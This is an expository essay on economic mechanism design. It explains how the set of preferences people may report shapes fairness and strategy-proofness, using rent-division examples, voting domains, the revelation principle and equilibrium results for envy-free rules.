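# Which preferences may people report? Restricted preference domains in direct revelation mechanisms, with examples from fair division

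## What a direct revelation mechanism asks people to report

A direct revelation mechanism is a procedure for making a joint decision in which each participant reports a preference and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome. Economists use such mechanisms to analyse auctions, votes and taxes, and some are used in practice, for instance to divide goods or rent. The designer must first decide which set of preferences people may report from. This set is the mechanism's domain, and dividing the rent of a shared flat shows how much can depend on it.

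Three roommates rent a flat with a large, a middle and a small room for 1,500 dollars a month. A website asks each of them to value the rooms in amounts that add up to the rent. It then assigns rooms and prices so that nobody would prefer another person's room at that person's price, which economists call an envy-free allocation. Suppose all three report 700 dollars for the large room, 500 for the middle one and 300 for the small one. Because they report the same values, every room must offer the same surplus of value over price, or someone would envy the occupant of a room with a larger surplus. Values and prices both add up to 1,500, so each surplus is zero and the prices must be 700, 500 and 300. According to their reports, the roommates are then indifferent between the rooms, so the website can assign them at random.

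Marta gets the large room at a rent of 700 dollars. She reported her true values for the rooms, but she has set aside only 500 dollars for rent. Each dollar above that has to come out of food or travel, or go on a credit card, and lowers her utility by the equivalent of 1 + r dollars, where r is positive. Her utility from the large room is therefore 700 − 700 − 200r, or −200r. The middle room at 500 dollars would give her a utility of zero, so she envies the roommate who has it by 200r, which is 100 dollars if r is 0.5.

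| Room | Value all three report | Price | Surplus by the reports | Marta's true position, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 700 | 700 | 0 | −100 |
| Middle | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The allocation is envy-free by the reports, and the website made no error in computing it. It had no field for the earmark.

The case adapts an example from *Expressive mechanisms for equitable rent division on a budget* (Velez, 2020), in which a tenant who has earmarked 500 dollars for rent is indifferent between the large room at 500 and a small one at 300. A rule based only on room values assumes that she stays indifferent if both rents rise by 200 dollars, so it may give her the large room at 700 while someone else gets the small one at 500. Her earmark is a soft budget, whereas a hard budget is an amount a person cannot exceed. *Fair Rent Division on a Budget* (Procaccia,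 Velez and Yu, 2020) studies hard budgets, under which an envy-free allocation may not exist.

### The domain, the rule and the game

Here, a preference is a ranking of all possible pairs of a room and a rent. Velez puts only weak conditions on people's true preferences. The ranking has no sudden jumps, a lower rent for the same room is always better, and for any two rooms, some difference in rent would make the person indifferent between them. The set of all preferences that meet these conditions, U, is the true domain. It contains Marta's preference and many stranger ones.

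Most practical work on rent uses a much smaller set, the quasi-linear preferences, in which a person who values a room at v and pays p for it gets v − p. A dollar then matters equally at every level of rent, so somebody who is indifferent between two rooms at two rents stays indifferent if both rents go up by the same amount. This fails for Marta once one of the rents passes 500. The best-known application is Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that ran from 2014 to 2022 and solved more than 30,000 rent problems (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang 2024, *Multi-Apartment Rent Division*). From April 2015 it used a method from *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, by Gal, Mash and colleagues, in which each person's room values sum to the rent, as in the case above. With quasi-linear reports an envy-free allocation always exists, and a computer can find one quickly even as the number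 of rooms grows.

The admissible domain, D, is the set of preferences that the designer allows people to report. It is a subset of U and may equal U. On Spliddit, D was the set of quasi-linear preferences. The allocation rule, g, picks one allocation for each combination of reports from D. Here, an allocation assigns each person a room and a rent, and the rents add up to the total.

D and g together define the direct revelation game. Each roommate's strategy is to report a preference in D, g determines the outcome from the reports, and each roommate judges that outcome by their true preference, which lies in U. A roommate whose true preference is outside D, like Marta, cannot report it. Velez still uses the name "revelation game" in such cases.

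Marta can still try to be honest, and there is more than one way to do so. Her first report gave what the rooms are worth to her with the budget left aside. Spliddit asked people to divide the rent among the rooms, and Velez observes that this question has a true answer even for someone with a preference like hers, namely the rents, adding up to 1,500 dollars, at which she would be equally content with any room. With r at 0.5, those rents are about 652, 519 and 329 dollars. Suppose she enters these numbers while the other two report 700, 500 and 300 as before. An envy-free allocation always assigns the rooms so that the occupants' reported values for them add up to the highest possible total, so she now gets the small room, at a price between 300 and about 306 dollars. By her true preference, she then envies the person in the middle room by less than 10 dollars. Both of her answers are sincere,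 so an instruction to "answer truthfully" does not settle which numbers she should enter, even though only the first exposes her to a lottery in which she may lose 100 dollars' worth of satisfaction.

### What "strategy-proof" and "envy-free" cover

Designers usually want two things of a rule. They want it to be fair, and they want people to have no reason to misreport.

An allocation is envy-free when every person likes their own share at least as well as anyone else's. For quasi-linear preferences, this means that v − p is at least as large for a person's own room as for every other room. A rule g is envy-free if, for every combination of reports in D, it picks an allocation that is envy-free by the reported preferences. That allocation may still not be envy-free by people's true preferences, as in Marta's flat.

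A rule is strategy-proof when no report does better for a person than the true one, whatever the others report. Write u for a person's true preference, w for any other report that person could make, and x for the reports of everyone else. The condition is that

u(share under g at reports u, x) ≥ u(share under g at reports w, x)

for all u, w and x in D. Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, define both properties in this way, for a domain fixed beforehand. The true preference u ranges over D and so does the misreport w. A designer who calls a rule strategy-proof has therefore promised something to people whose true preference is in D, and has promised nothing to Marta.

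A mechanism's promise can amount to very little when its domain is very small. Bhattacharya and Khare study the division of a cake, or a strip of land, between two people who each get one connected piece. Each person has a balanced cut, the point where they find the left and right pieces equally good. Let the domain D contain only preferences whose balanced cut is the midpoint, and let the rule always give the left half to the first person and the right half to the second. This rule is envy-free for everybody in D, and it is strategy-proof because reports don't affect the division. But if the first person cares mostly about the right-hand end and has a balanced cut seven tenths of the way along, they will envy the second person whatever they report.

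The same paper argues that, for any mechanism of this type, shrinking D preserves both strategy-proofness and envy-freeness. Removing some admissible reports, with the rule otherwise unchanged, keeps a strategy-proof rule strategy-proof because the people who remain in the domain have fewer misreports to choose from. An envy-free rule stays envy-free because envy-freeness is a condition on each combination of reports separately. But a smaller D can leave more people without these guarantees, because their true preferences are no longer in it.

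In rent division, even the quasi-linear domain is too large for a rule to be both envy-free and strategyproof, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang note. Suppose two roommates share a rent of $1,000. Alma values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, and Boris values each at $500. Alma gets the large room in any envy-free allocation, and its price can be anything between the two reported values for it, here $500 and $700. Whatever price the rule picks in this range, one of them can gain by misreporting. If the price is above $500, Alma can report a value for the large room just over $500. She still gets the room, and its price falls to between $500 and her new report. If the price is exactly $500, Boris can report a value for the large room just under $700. Alma still gets it, but she now pays nearly $700, and the price of Boris's room drops from $500 to just over $300.

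When a mechanism makes truthful reporting the best strategy, that result often depends on which preferences people may report. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives a well-known example. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed how to decide on a public project, such as a bridge, so that each person does best by reporting their true willingness to pay, whatever the others do. Their theorem assumes that utility is quasi-linear.

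### The revelation principle, and why it does not pick the domain

The revelation principle holds that whatever people can achieve in equilibrium under any mechanism, they can also achieve under a direct mechanism in which everyone reports the truth and nobody gains by lying. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no participant can gain by deviating alone. This theorem might seem to make the choice of D unimportant. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, later extended it independently. Myerson's *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) states it for institutions of every kind.

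The proof turns any mechanism with an equilibrium into one that asks people to report their types, where a person's type is everything they privately know, including their preference. Suppose a person of type t sends the message m(t) in an equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the new mechanism, when somebody reports t, a mediator works out m(t), feeds it into the original mechanism and carries out the result. Reporting another type t′ has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the original mechanism, which a person of type t had no reason to do in equilibrium. So honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and the outcome is the same as before.

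The construction works because each person can report any type, including their own. In the Academy's formal version, each person announces an element of the full set of possible types, so in the terms used here, D equals U from the outset. If the messages available to people depend on their type, the principle can fail. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) works out when it still holds. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) restates a later answer for its own setting, which is that the principle holds exactly when imitation is transitive, meaning that if one type can pass for a second and the second for a third, the first can pass for the third.

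When people can make only some false reports, a mechanism may reach the desired outcome only if some of them misreport. Suppose a school wants to admit middling and strong applicants and reject weak ones. A weak applicant can pass for middling and a middling one for strong, but a weak one cannot pass for strong. If the school admits only applicants who present themselves as strong, it gets the class it wants, although every middling applicant has exaggerated. If it also admits those who say they are middling, weak applicants can get in by saying the same.

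Marta's difficulty is different. Everybody in her flat faces the same menu of reports, and her type is missing from it. The revelation principle applies to the game she plays, but the direct mechanism it describes is not the website she uses. Suppose the three roommates reach an equilibrium on the website, each entering whatever room values serve them best. Then a direct mechanism on the whole of U reproduces the result. The roommates describe their full preferences, earmarks included, and a mediator computes the room values each would have entered and runs the old rule on those. The two mechanisms are equivalent at that equilibrium, provided that people can describe their full preferences and that they play that equilibrium. This equivalence doesn't settle whether the designer should keep the website as it is or ask for full preferences. The Academy's paper also cautions that a mechanism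 with one good equilibrium may have bad ones.

The mediator's rule also differs from the one a designer would naturally write for the larger domain. It simulates people's strategic entries, whereas the natural rule would treat the full preferences they report as true and compute an envy-free allocation from them. The natural rule creates a new game with new possible misreports, and the revelation principle does not guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium of that game. The principle is very useful for working out which outcomes are attainable, but it leaves the choice of D open for a designer who has to draw up the questionnaire.

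### Three demands on the domain

Velez concludes the paper on soft budgets with three criteria for an admissible domain. It should be expressive enough to include common preferences, so that a person who answers truthfully gets what the designer promised. It should control incentives well enough that people who misreport cannot lead the group to a bad outcome. It should also be simple enough that people can answer the questions and a computer can find the allocation.

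A larger domain D lets more people report their true preferences, but it also makes reports longer and gives people more ways to lie. If D is the whole of U, everyone can in principle tell the truth, but no finite list of numbers describes every such preference, and each person may claim any sensitivity to rent. If D holds a single preference, nobody can lie, but there is nothing to report and the designer learns nothing about anyone. The quasi-linear domain lies in between. With three rooms and a fixed total rent, each person reports two numbers, and the third is whatever is left of the rent. Reporting a soft budget like Marta's takes two more numbers, the earmark and the rate r, and her roommates could exaggerate these as easily as she could report them truthfully.

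## When the admissible reports define a game

A preference domain and a rule do not always define a game that people can play. The designer has to fix each person's set of allowed reports in advance, so that it does not depend on what others report. Each report has to stand for one preference. The rule has to select one outcome for every combination of reports, breaking ties where several outcomes are equally good. People must also be able to give their reports as a finite list of numbers or answers. Spliddit's rent calculator met these conditions, but several natural domains do not, and a change that restores one condition can violate another.

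### A set of reports that does not depend on the others

In a game, any strategy of one player can be played against any strategy of another. So each person needs a domain of their own, and every combination of reports from these domains must be admissible. A well-known domain in voting theory fails this test. It consists of all combinations of rankings that have a Condorcet winner, which is an alternative that beats every other one in a majority vote between the two. In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Campbell and Kelly (2003) prove that, with an odd number of voters and at least three alternatives, the only non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule on this domain that can select every alternative is the one that selects the Condorcet winner. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, because someone who prefers y to the winner x already counts for y in the vote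 between the two, so no change to their ballot can make y beat x.

But this domain restricts combinations of rankings, so a ballot can be admissible beside some ballots and inadmissible beside others. Suppose Ida ranks x over y over z, Jon ranks y over z over x, and Kim ranks z over y over x. Here y is the Condorcet winner. If Kim reports z over x over y instead, there is a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The theorem leaves this misreport out of account because the resulting combination is outside the domain. Kim, with a ballot paper in hand, can still write it down, and the rule then has to select something:

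- If it selects z, Kim has gained.
- If it selects x, Ida can gain in a situation where her true ranking is x over z over y and Kim's is z over x over y. The honest winner there is z, and she gets x by producing the cycle.
- If it selects y, Jon can gain in the same way when his true ranking is y over x over z.

Whatever the rule selects at the cycle, somebody can exploit it. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if both put the same alternative first. If only such profiles are admissible, Campbell and Kelly point out, even the rule "select Ida's second choice" is strategy-proof, because to get her favourite, x, Ida would have to put x second and something else first, which is inadmissible as long as Jon puts x first.

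The remedy is to restrict each person's rankings separately. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that, for some sets of rankings, a Condorcet winner always exists when an odd number of voters each report a ranking from the set. The best-known example is the set of single-peaked rankings, in which the alternatives lie on a line and each person likes the alternatives on either side of their favourite less the further they are from it.

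Requiring room values to add up to the rent causes no such problem, because each roommate can meet the requirement without knowing what the others enter. It doesn't rule out any quasi-linear preference either. Adding the same amount to all of someone's room values doesn't change how they compare rooms at given rents, so each quasi-linear preference has exactly one list of values that adds up to the rent. The set of envy-free allocations is therefore the same with or without the requirement.

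It can still affect which envy-free allocation the rule picks. The rule that Gal and colleagues designed for Spliddit chooses the envy-free allocation that gives the worst-off person the largest possible surplus. Because this compares surpluses across people, they acknowledge that they assume equal sums "with loss of generality". For example, Alma and Boris again share a rent of 1,000 dollars. Alma would pay up to 400 dollars more for the large room than for the small one, and Boris likes both equally. Each line of the table describes these same preferences.

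| Convention for the values | Alma (large, small) | Boris (large, small) | Rent of the large room |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up to the rent | 700, 300 | 500, 500 | 600 |
| The least-valued room counts as 0 | 400, 0 | 0, 0 | 700 |
| The most-valued room counts as 700 | 700, 300 | 700, 700 | 500 |

Changing the convention moves the rent of Alma's room across the whole envy-free range. The game needs a single convention, because otherwise Alma could enter 600 and 200, which express the same preference, and cut her rent to 550 dollars. Gal and colleagues also assume that values cannot be negative, which does exclude some preferences. Somebody in Marta's flat might take the small room only if paid 300 dollars and value the other two at 900 each. Those values add up to 1,500, but that person cannot report them because one is negative.

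### Questions with a true answer

The rule takes preferences as its input, but a website has to infer them from people's answers to questions. Velez wants each question to have a true answer that the person answering knows. This is difficult when someone's true preference lies outside the domain. Suppose the website asked Marta how much more she would pay for the large room than for the middle one. With her earmark of 500 dollars and r at 0.5, her answer depends on the price of the middle room. It is 200 dollars if that room costs 300, about 167 if it costs 400 and about 133 if it costs 500. A person with a quasi-linear preference would give the same figure at every price.

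Spliddit's question does have one true answer for her, the rents of about 652, 519 and 329 dollars at which she is indifferent between the rooms. At a rent p above 500 dollars, the large room gives her a utility of 700 − p − 0.5(p − 500) = 950 − 1.5p, and the middle room gives 750 − 1.5p. At a rent below 500, the small room gives 300 − p. Setting all three utilities equal to u and making the rents add up to 1,500 yields those three rents and a u of about −29.

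These are the only rents that add up to 1,500 dollars and give the same utility in every room. For each level of utility, every room has exactly one rent that gives it. As the level falls, all the rents rise, so their sum equals 1,500 dollars at only one level. Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, notes that such a unique list exists for every preference in the true domain.

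The quasi-linear preference used in place of Marta's actual one therefore depends on how the website words its question. If it asks what the rooms are worth to her, ignoring her budget, the large room is worth 200 dollars more than the middle one. If it asks for the rents that leave her indifferent, the difference is 133 dollars.

The choice between these stand-ins matters to Marta because in an envy-free allocation nobody pays more for their room than they entered for it. A person's surpluses over all rooms add up to zero, and the surplus on their own room is at least as large as any other, so it cannot be negative. Marta's worst possible utility is −100 if she enters 700, 500 and 300 dollars, but −29 if she enters 652, 519 and 329. Compared with her indifference list, any three numbers other than 652, 519 and 329 that add up to the rent would overstate at least one room, and she might get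 that room at that price. Velez proves more generally that an honest report has the best worst case under rules that admit full preferences.

A domain with soft budgets needs more questions. Velez proposes asking Spliddit's question, then the budget, and then, for someone like Marta, what rebate on the small room at 329 dollars would be as good as one dollar off the large room at 652. Her answer is 1.50 dollars, so r is 0.5. Adding the penalty to the rents she named gives about 729, 529 and 329 dollars. The gaps are 200 dollars each, as in her true values, so her answers determine her preference exactly.

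This method can fail for a tenant who finds all the rooms equally good. She always prefers the room with the lower rent, whatever her budget and her r, so her choices between rooms at given rents cannot reveal r. A rule that depends only on preferences does not need r, but a rule that compares surpluses across people does. For that case, Velez suggests asking her how hard it is for her to go over budget compared with her roommates. That question is about the strength of her feeling, and it is much less clear that it has a true answer.

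### An outcome for every combination of reports

Even Spliddit's question can have no answer for someone with a hard budget. If Marta could not pay more than 500 dollars for any room, she could afford every room only if each rented for 500, since the rents must add up to 1,500. But at equal rents she prefers the large room.

The rule has a similar problem. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of two people who share a rent of 1,000 dollars, both value the rooms at 800 and 200, and both have a budget of 600. As in Marta's flat, identical values mean that both rooms must offer the same surplus. If the large room costs p, then 800 − p = 200 − (1,000 − p), so p is 800, which neither can pay. Their budgets add up to 1,200 dollars, so together they can afford the flat. But if the large room costs 600, its occupant has a surplus of 200 dollars, while the other person pays 400 for the small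 room, has a deficit of 200, and envies the first. If the rule is "pick an affordable envy-free allocation", there is no allocation to pick, so the game has no outcome at this pair of reports.

The designer cannot just exclude the reports that cause the problem. If both roommates report "800 and 200, with a budget of 600", there is no outcome. But the same report works if the other roommate has the same budget and values both rooms at 500, since the large room can then cost anything from 500 to 600 dollars. Excluding only the bad pairs would make one person's admissible reports depend on the other's, as in the voting example. The designer could admit only budgets at least as high as the person's highest room value. An affordable envy-free allocation would then always exist, because nobody pays more than the value they reported for their room, but for the same reason the budgets would never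 affect the result.

Another option is to complete the rule with a fallback. The one used by Procaccia and colleagues keeps the allocation envy-free and makes the largest overshoot of any budget as small as possible, which in the example means 800 and 200 dollars. In *Fair Rent Division*, Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025) let each person state a separate limit for each room and let landlords or roommates set a minimum and maximum rent for each room. Their algorithms find an envy-free allocation within all these limits or certify that there is none. A game based on these algorithms still needs a fallback for cases where no such allocation exists. Limits on rent can rule out every envy-free allocation even when all reports are quasi-linear. According to Gal and colleagues, Spliddit first looked for an envy-free allocation without negative rents and allowed negative rents if it found none.

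The designer can also restrict the preferences themselves. The usual restriction is the compensation assumption, under which, whatever one room costs, some rent for any other room would make it exactly as good. This is one of the three conditions that define the true domain, and if everybody's preference meets all three, an envy-free allocation exists for every combination of reports. The hard budget violates the compensation assumption. The small room at 200 dollars gives a surplus of zero. The large room is strictly better than that at 600 dollars and out of reach at 601, so no rent makes it exactly as good as the small room at 200.

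A soft budget meets the assumption. If each dollar of rent above 600 costs each person an extra 50 cents, both are indifferent between the small room at 200 dollars and the large one at about 733. The envy-free rents are then 760 and 240, and both rooms give a utility of −40 at those rents.

A firm that divides tasks and a wage fund among its staff cannot pay anyone a negative wage, and the fund may be too small to make up for an unpleasant task. For such cases, *Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016) states the compensation assumption relative to the fund. However the fund is divided among the others, a person who gets no money must find the task and wage of someone who does get some at least as good as their own. Fair allocations then exist even if one participant's preference violates this assumption, but they may not exist if two participants' preferences do, for instance if two people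 want the same task and do not care about money.

*Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999) proves that an envy-free division of the rent exists without assuming quasi-linear preferences. It assumes instead that each tenant finds some room acceptable however the rent is divided, that each prefers a free room to one that costs money, and that a room a tenant chooses at every step of a converging series of rents is still among their choices at the limit. The hard budget breaks only the third condition. Both people would choose the small room whenever the large one costs more than 600 dollars, but at exactly 600 they strictly prefer the large one, so they would not choose different rooms at any rent.

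### Ties and limit Nash equilibrium

When several allocations are envy-free, the rule must choose one, and this choice can leave the game without an equilibrium. Velez illustrates the problem with Ann and Bob, who own a company together and want to separate. The company is worth 1.2 million dollars to Ann and 1 million to Bob. An arbitrator who doesn't know these values asks for them, gives the company to whoever reports more, and has that person pay the other a quarter of the sum of the two reports. If both are honest, Ann gets the company and pays Bob 550,000 dollars.

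Suppose the arbitrator resolves ties in Bob's favour. If Ann reports more than Bob, she gets the company, but she has no best report, because she can always pay a little less by moving closer to his report and she loses the company if she matches it. If the reports are equal and below 1.2 million, Ann gains by going slightly higher, and if they are equal and above 1 million, Bob gains by going slightly lower. If Bob reports more, he gains by coming down to Ann's figure. The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each of them makes a single definite report. It would have one if ties were resolved in Ann's favour, but to choose that rule the arbitrator would have to know that she values the company more.

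The difficulty is small in terms of money, and the concept of a limit Nash equilibrium outcome makes use of this. Suppose Ann reports 1,104,000 dollars and Bob 1,100,000. She gets the company and pays 551,000. By changing her report, she could save at most 1,000 dollars, and Bob could gain at most 1,000 by changing his. Let ε be any positive amount. A combination of reports v is an ε-equilibrium if nobody can gain more than ε by reporting something else, so that

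uᵢ(g(v with i's report replaced by w)) ≤ uᵢ(g(v)) + ε

for every person i and every w in D, where uᵢ is i's true utility. The reports above are an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1,000 dollars. If Ann reports 1,100,400 and Bob keeps to his figure, the payment is 550,100 and neither can gain more than 100. Take such a sequence with ε shrinking to zero and look at the allocations that the rule produces along the way. If they approach some allocation, that allocation is a limit Nash equilibrium outcome. Here it is the one in which Ann has the company and pays 550,000 dollars.

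However, if both report 1.1 million, the rule gives the company to Bob. A limit outcome is therefore not always the outcome the rule produces at the limit of the reports. Velez notes that the reports in the sequence may even move further apart while the outcomes converge, which makes theorems about limit outcomes harder to prove.

The designer could also avoid the problem by admitting reports only in whole thousands, and then 1,101,000 from Ann and 1,100,000 from Bob would be an ordinary equilibrium. Alternatively, theorists can treat the tie-breaking as part of the equilibrium, or let the rule return a set of allocations. Velez prefers limit outcomes because they apply to any rule that picks a single allocation, and because they isolate tie-breaking as the only reason the equilibrium is missing.

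### Reports of finite length

Finite reports cannot describe every preference in the true domain for rent, because a person's trade-offs between rooms and money can change at every level of rent. The same is true of the standard textbook domain for trade in divisible goods, where preferences are monotone (people always like more of each good) and convex (people prefer mixtures to extremes). Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, observes that people could not communicate such preferences in finite time.

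Tierney requires the encoding to be continuous, so that similar preferences get similar messages. Without this requirement, counting the possible preferences would not rule out a finite encoding, because a real number has infinitely many digits and a single one could in principle encode an entire curve. But two people with almost identical preferences might then have to send completely different numbers. Tierney considers people who want two goods in a particular proportion, like left and right shoes, except that the proportion may change as they get more. Each such preference corresponds to a rising path through the space of bundles. These paths alone form a set of infinite dimension, so no continuous encoding can give each of them its own finite list of numbers.

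A rule may not need all this information, though. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proposed in 1996 to let each person send a message computed from their preference, and to call the message space sufficient if the messages determine the same outcome as the full preferences. Two preferences can share a message if they lead to the same outcome whatever the others report. A report can then correspond to a class of preferences instead of exactly one, provided that differences within the class never affect the outcome.

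Tierney asks which rules for trading two goods need only finitely many numbers per person. Everyone starts with the same bundle. The rule must be strategy-proof and continuous, treat people alike regardless of their names, and leave nobody worse off than with their initial bundle. If a person doesn't trade under either of two reports, switching between them must not change what others get. Tierney proves that under any such rule with n people, all trade takes place at one of at most n − 1 prices, fixed before anyone reports. The price used depends on how many people want to buy rather than sell the first good at that price.

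With two people, there is a single price. Suppose it is one kilo of flour per litre of oil, and each person has 10 kilos of flour and 10 litres of oil. One would like to swap 4 kilos of flour for oil, and the other would like to swap 6 litres of oil for flour. Each reports that one number, and they swap 4 kilos for 4 litres. The person who wanted to swap 6 gets no more by claiming 10, and gets less by claiming 3. If both want more oil at this price, they do not trade, even though another price might have suited both.

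The short messages are only part of the reason efficiency is lost. Earlier theorems had shown that no strategy-proof rule for such trade is efficient if it also respects people's ownership of what they bring, so Tierney gives up efficiency from the start. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had also arrived at fixed prices in 1995 without any limit on messages, from a stronger condition on how people may affect each other's shares. Still, Tierney's result shows how much a designer gives up in this setting by requiring finite reports together with the other conditions. Its definition of finite is broad, allowing numbers of unlimited precision.

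For rent, Su's procedure asks roommates a finite number of questions instead of having them report their whole preferences. Each division of a rent among three rooms is a point in a triangle. The procedure cuts this triangle into many small ones and assigns each corner to one of the roommates, so that every small triangle has a corner for each of them. It then asks the roommates, at one corner after another, which room they would take at those rents. A combinatorial result called Sperner's lemma guarantees that the answers lead to a small triangle in which the three choose different rooms. The rents at its corners are nearly the same, so any one of these divisions is envy-free up to a small error. Smaller triangles reduce the error but require more questions. Gal and colleagues consider this kind of questioning very cumbersome, and the procedure is no longer a direct revelation mechanism,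 since nobody reports a whole preference.

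## The view that a report is only a message

In classical mechanism design, as Velez describes it, the analyst asks whether people's incentives lead them to a socially good outcome. It makes no difference whether they report private information or send abstract messages. On this view, Marta's three numbers are a move in a game. If all three roommates choose their numbers as well as they can and end up with an allocation that is envy-free by their true preferences, the designer has kept the promise, even though no admissible report describes Marta's preferences. The messages need not even look like preferences. In *Divide-and-Permute*, Thomson (2004) constructs simple games in which players propose divisions of the goods and permutations of the shares, and whose Nash equilibria produce exactly the envy-free allocations.

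Marta can already use the website in this way. Suppose her roommates each value the large, middle and small rooms at 700, 500 and 300 dollars, and enter those values. Marta enters 600, 550 and 350, which are neither her values nor the rents at which she is indifferent. The occupants' reported values would add up to 1,400 dollars with Marta in the large room and 1,550 with her in either of the others, so she gets the middle or the small room. The rents stay at 700, 500 and 300 because all three people report a difference of 200 dollars between the middle and the small room, and the two roommates agree on how much more the large room is worth. Marta pays 500 dollars for the middle room or 300 for the small one, and either gives her a utility of zero. The large room would give her −100, so she envies nobody.

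She could not do better with any other entry. If she paid less for a room than her two roommates entered for it, they would together pay more than they entered for their own rooms, and they would envy her according to their reports.

### The theorem on quasi-linear reports

Velez gives a theorem that extends this far beyond Marta's flat. Take any envy-free rule g that accepts only quasi-linear reports, whichever envy-free allocation it picks and however it breaks ties. Let u be any combination of true preferences from U, quasi-linear or not, and let F(u) be the set of allocations that are envy-free by u. Then

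limit Nash equilibrium outcomes of the game = F(u).

So the allocations that strategic roommates might settle on are exactly those in which nobody truly envies another. In this problem, every envy-free allocation is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In Marta's flat, F(u) contains only allocations in which the rents are 700, 500 and 300 dollars and Marta has the middle or the small room.

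The result grew out of a simpler problem that Tadenuma and Thomson (1995) studied in *Games of Fair Division*, in which several people have an equal claim to a single indivisible good and those who don't get it receive money. They proved that no rule that picks one envy-free allocation is strategy-proof here either, and then asked which allocations result when people manipulate such a rule. Their main conclusion, according to Andersson, Ehlers and Svensson (2014) in *Least Manipulable Envy-free Rules in Economies with Indivisibilities*, was that the equilibrium allocations are exactly the ones that are envy-free by the true preferences. Carmen Beviá generalised this in 2010, and Fujinaka and Wakayama, and also Velez, did so in 2011. Velez stated the version for quasi-linear reports and arbitrary true preferences in 2018 and proved it in the paper on soft budgets.

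Fujinaka and Sakai (2005), in *Allocations most realizable through strategic manipulation*, point out that the 1995 result needs a technical condition that rules picking a single allocation can hardly meet. They prove a version for such rules, still with one object. The rule need not be envy-free, as long as it is efficient, treats people with equal reports equally, changes payments only slightly when reports change slightly, and gives each of n people at least one nth of what they say the object is worth to them. For example, three siblings inherit a piano worth 300 dollars to Rosa, 500 to Sven and 900 to Tom. A rule based on the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, gives Tom the piano and has him pay 100 dollars to Rosa and 200 to Sven. Rosa envies Sven, but she can raise the amount she receives to 167 dollars by claiming that the piano is worth 500 to her. Such misreporting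 continues until Rosa and Sven get the same amount, between 167 and 300 dollars, and the allocations in that range are the envy-free ones.

Fujinaka and Sakai also conclude that if strategic play always leads to the set of efficient and envy-free allocations, a designer cannot use these rules to achieve any other distributional aim. Spliddit's rule favoured the worst-off person, but this has no effect on which allocations are possible in equilibrium if everybody is strategic. Alma and Boris can end up with any envy-free rent for the large room, from 500 to 700 dollars.

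### Why somebody who envies can gain

Suppose the rule has computed an allocation from quasi-linear reports, and one person, by her true preference, envies another. Her next step depends on whether a chain of indifferences leads from the envied person to her. In such a chain, the envied person is indifferent, by report, between their own room and a second one, whose occupant is indifferent between it and a third, and so on until the chain reaches her room. Everybody in the chain can then move one room along at the current rents without creating envy according to the reports, and she can get the room she wants by reporting that she slightly prefers it at these rents. When Marta had the large room at 700 dollars, the roommate in the middle room was indifferent between the two by report, so a chain of one step was enough.

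If there is no such chain, she can get a lower rent. Let her group consist of her and everyone from whom a chain leads to her. According to their reports, people outside this group strictly prefer their own shares to any share inside it. The rents inside the group can therefore all fall by one small amount, and the rents outside can all rise by another, without creating envy in the reports. Comparisons within each group stay the same because the reports are quasi-linear. If a total of Δ dollars in rent shifts from her group to the others, she saves at least Δ/n.

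Suppose Boris reports 500 dollars for each room but actually values the large one at 650 and the small one at 350. Alma reports 700 and 300, and the rule sets the rents at 600 and 400. Boris gets the small room and, by his true values, envies Alma by 100 dollars. But Alma strictly prefers her own room according to her report, so no chain leads from her to him. If Boris reports 690 and 310 instead, Alma still gets the large room, at a rent of at least 690 dollars. Boris then pays at most 310, so his true surplus is at least 40, while the large room would give him −40 or less.

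Andersson and colleagues show how to construct the misreport. Holding the other people's reports fixed, she considers all allocations that are envy-free by those reports and her own true preference, and picks the one she likes best. She reports its rents as her values, adding a small amount ε for the room she gets in it. Every envy-free rule then gives her that room at a rent less than ε above its rent in that allocation. The paper also proves that no report in U can do better for her than that allocation. The quasi-linear domain therefore always contains an almost optimal misreport, even when it doesn't contain her true preference.

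For limit outcomes, it isn't enough that she can gain at each step, because the reports in the sequence keep changing and her gain might shrink to zero. Velez shows that it doesn't. Let η be the increase in rent that would make the envied room no better than her own. There are fixed fractions ω₁ and ω₂, which do not depend on the reports, and a quasi-linear report that gets her something at least as good as the worse of her own room with a rebate of ω₁η and the envied room at ω₂η above its current rent. Both are strictly better than what she has, so her gain does not vanish while the envy remains. A sequence of reports from which nobody can gain much therefore cannot lead to that allocation.

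Conversely, people can reach every truly envy-free allocation. Each person enters the rents of that allocation as their values and adds a cent for the room they are meant to get. The rule must then choose this assignment, at rents within a few cents of the target. If one person deviates, the others have still entered nearly identical lists, so the deviator, like Marta, cannot get any room for noticeably less than its listed rent. At the listed rents, the deviator already has their favourite room, because the allocation is truly envy-free.

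In such an equilibrium, the reports list the rents that everybody expects and contain almost nothing about what the rooms are worth to anyone. This fits the view that a report is only a message. But Alma and Boris can sustain a rent of 650 dollars for the large room by both entering about 650 and 350, or a rent of 520 by both entering about 520 and 480. The theorem therefore assumes that they already agree on the rents, although they presumably went to the website to find out what the rents should be.

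### Simplifications that add no equilibria

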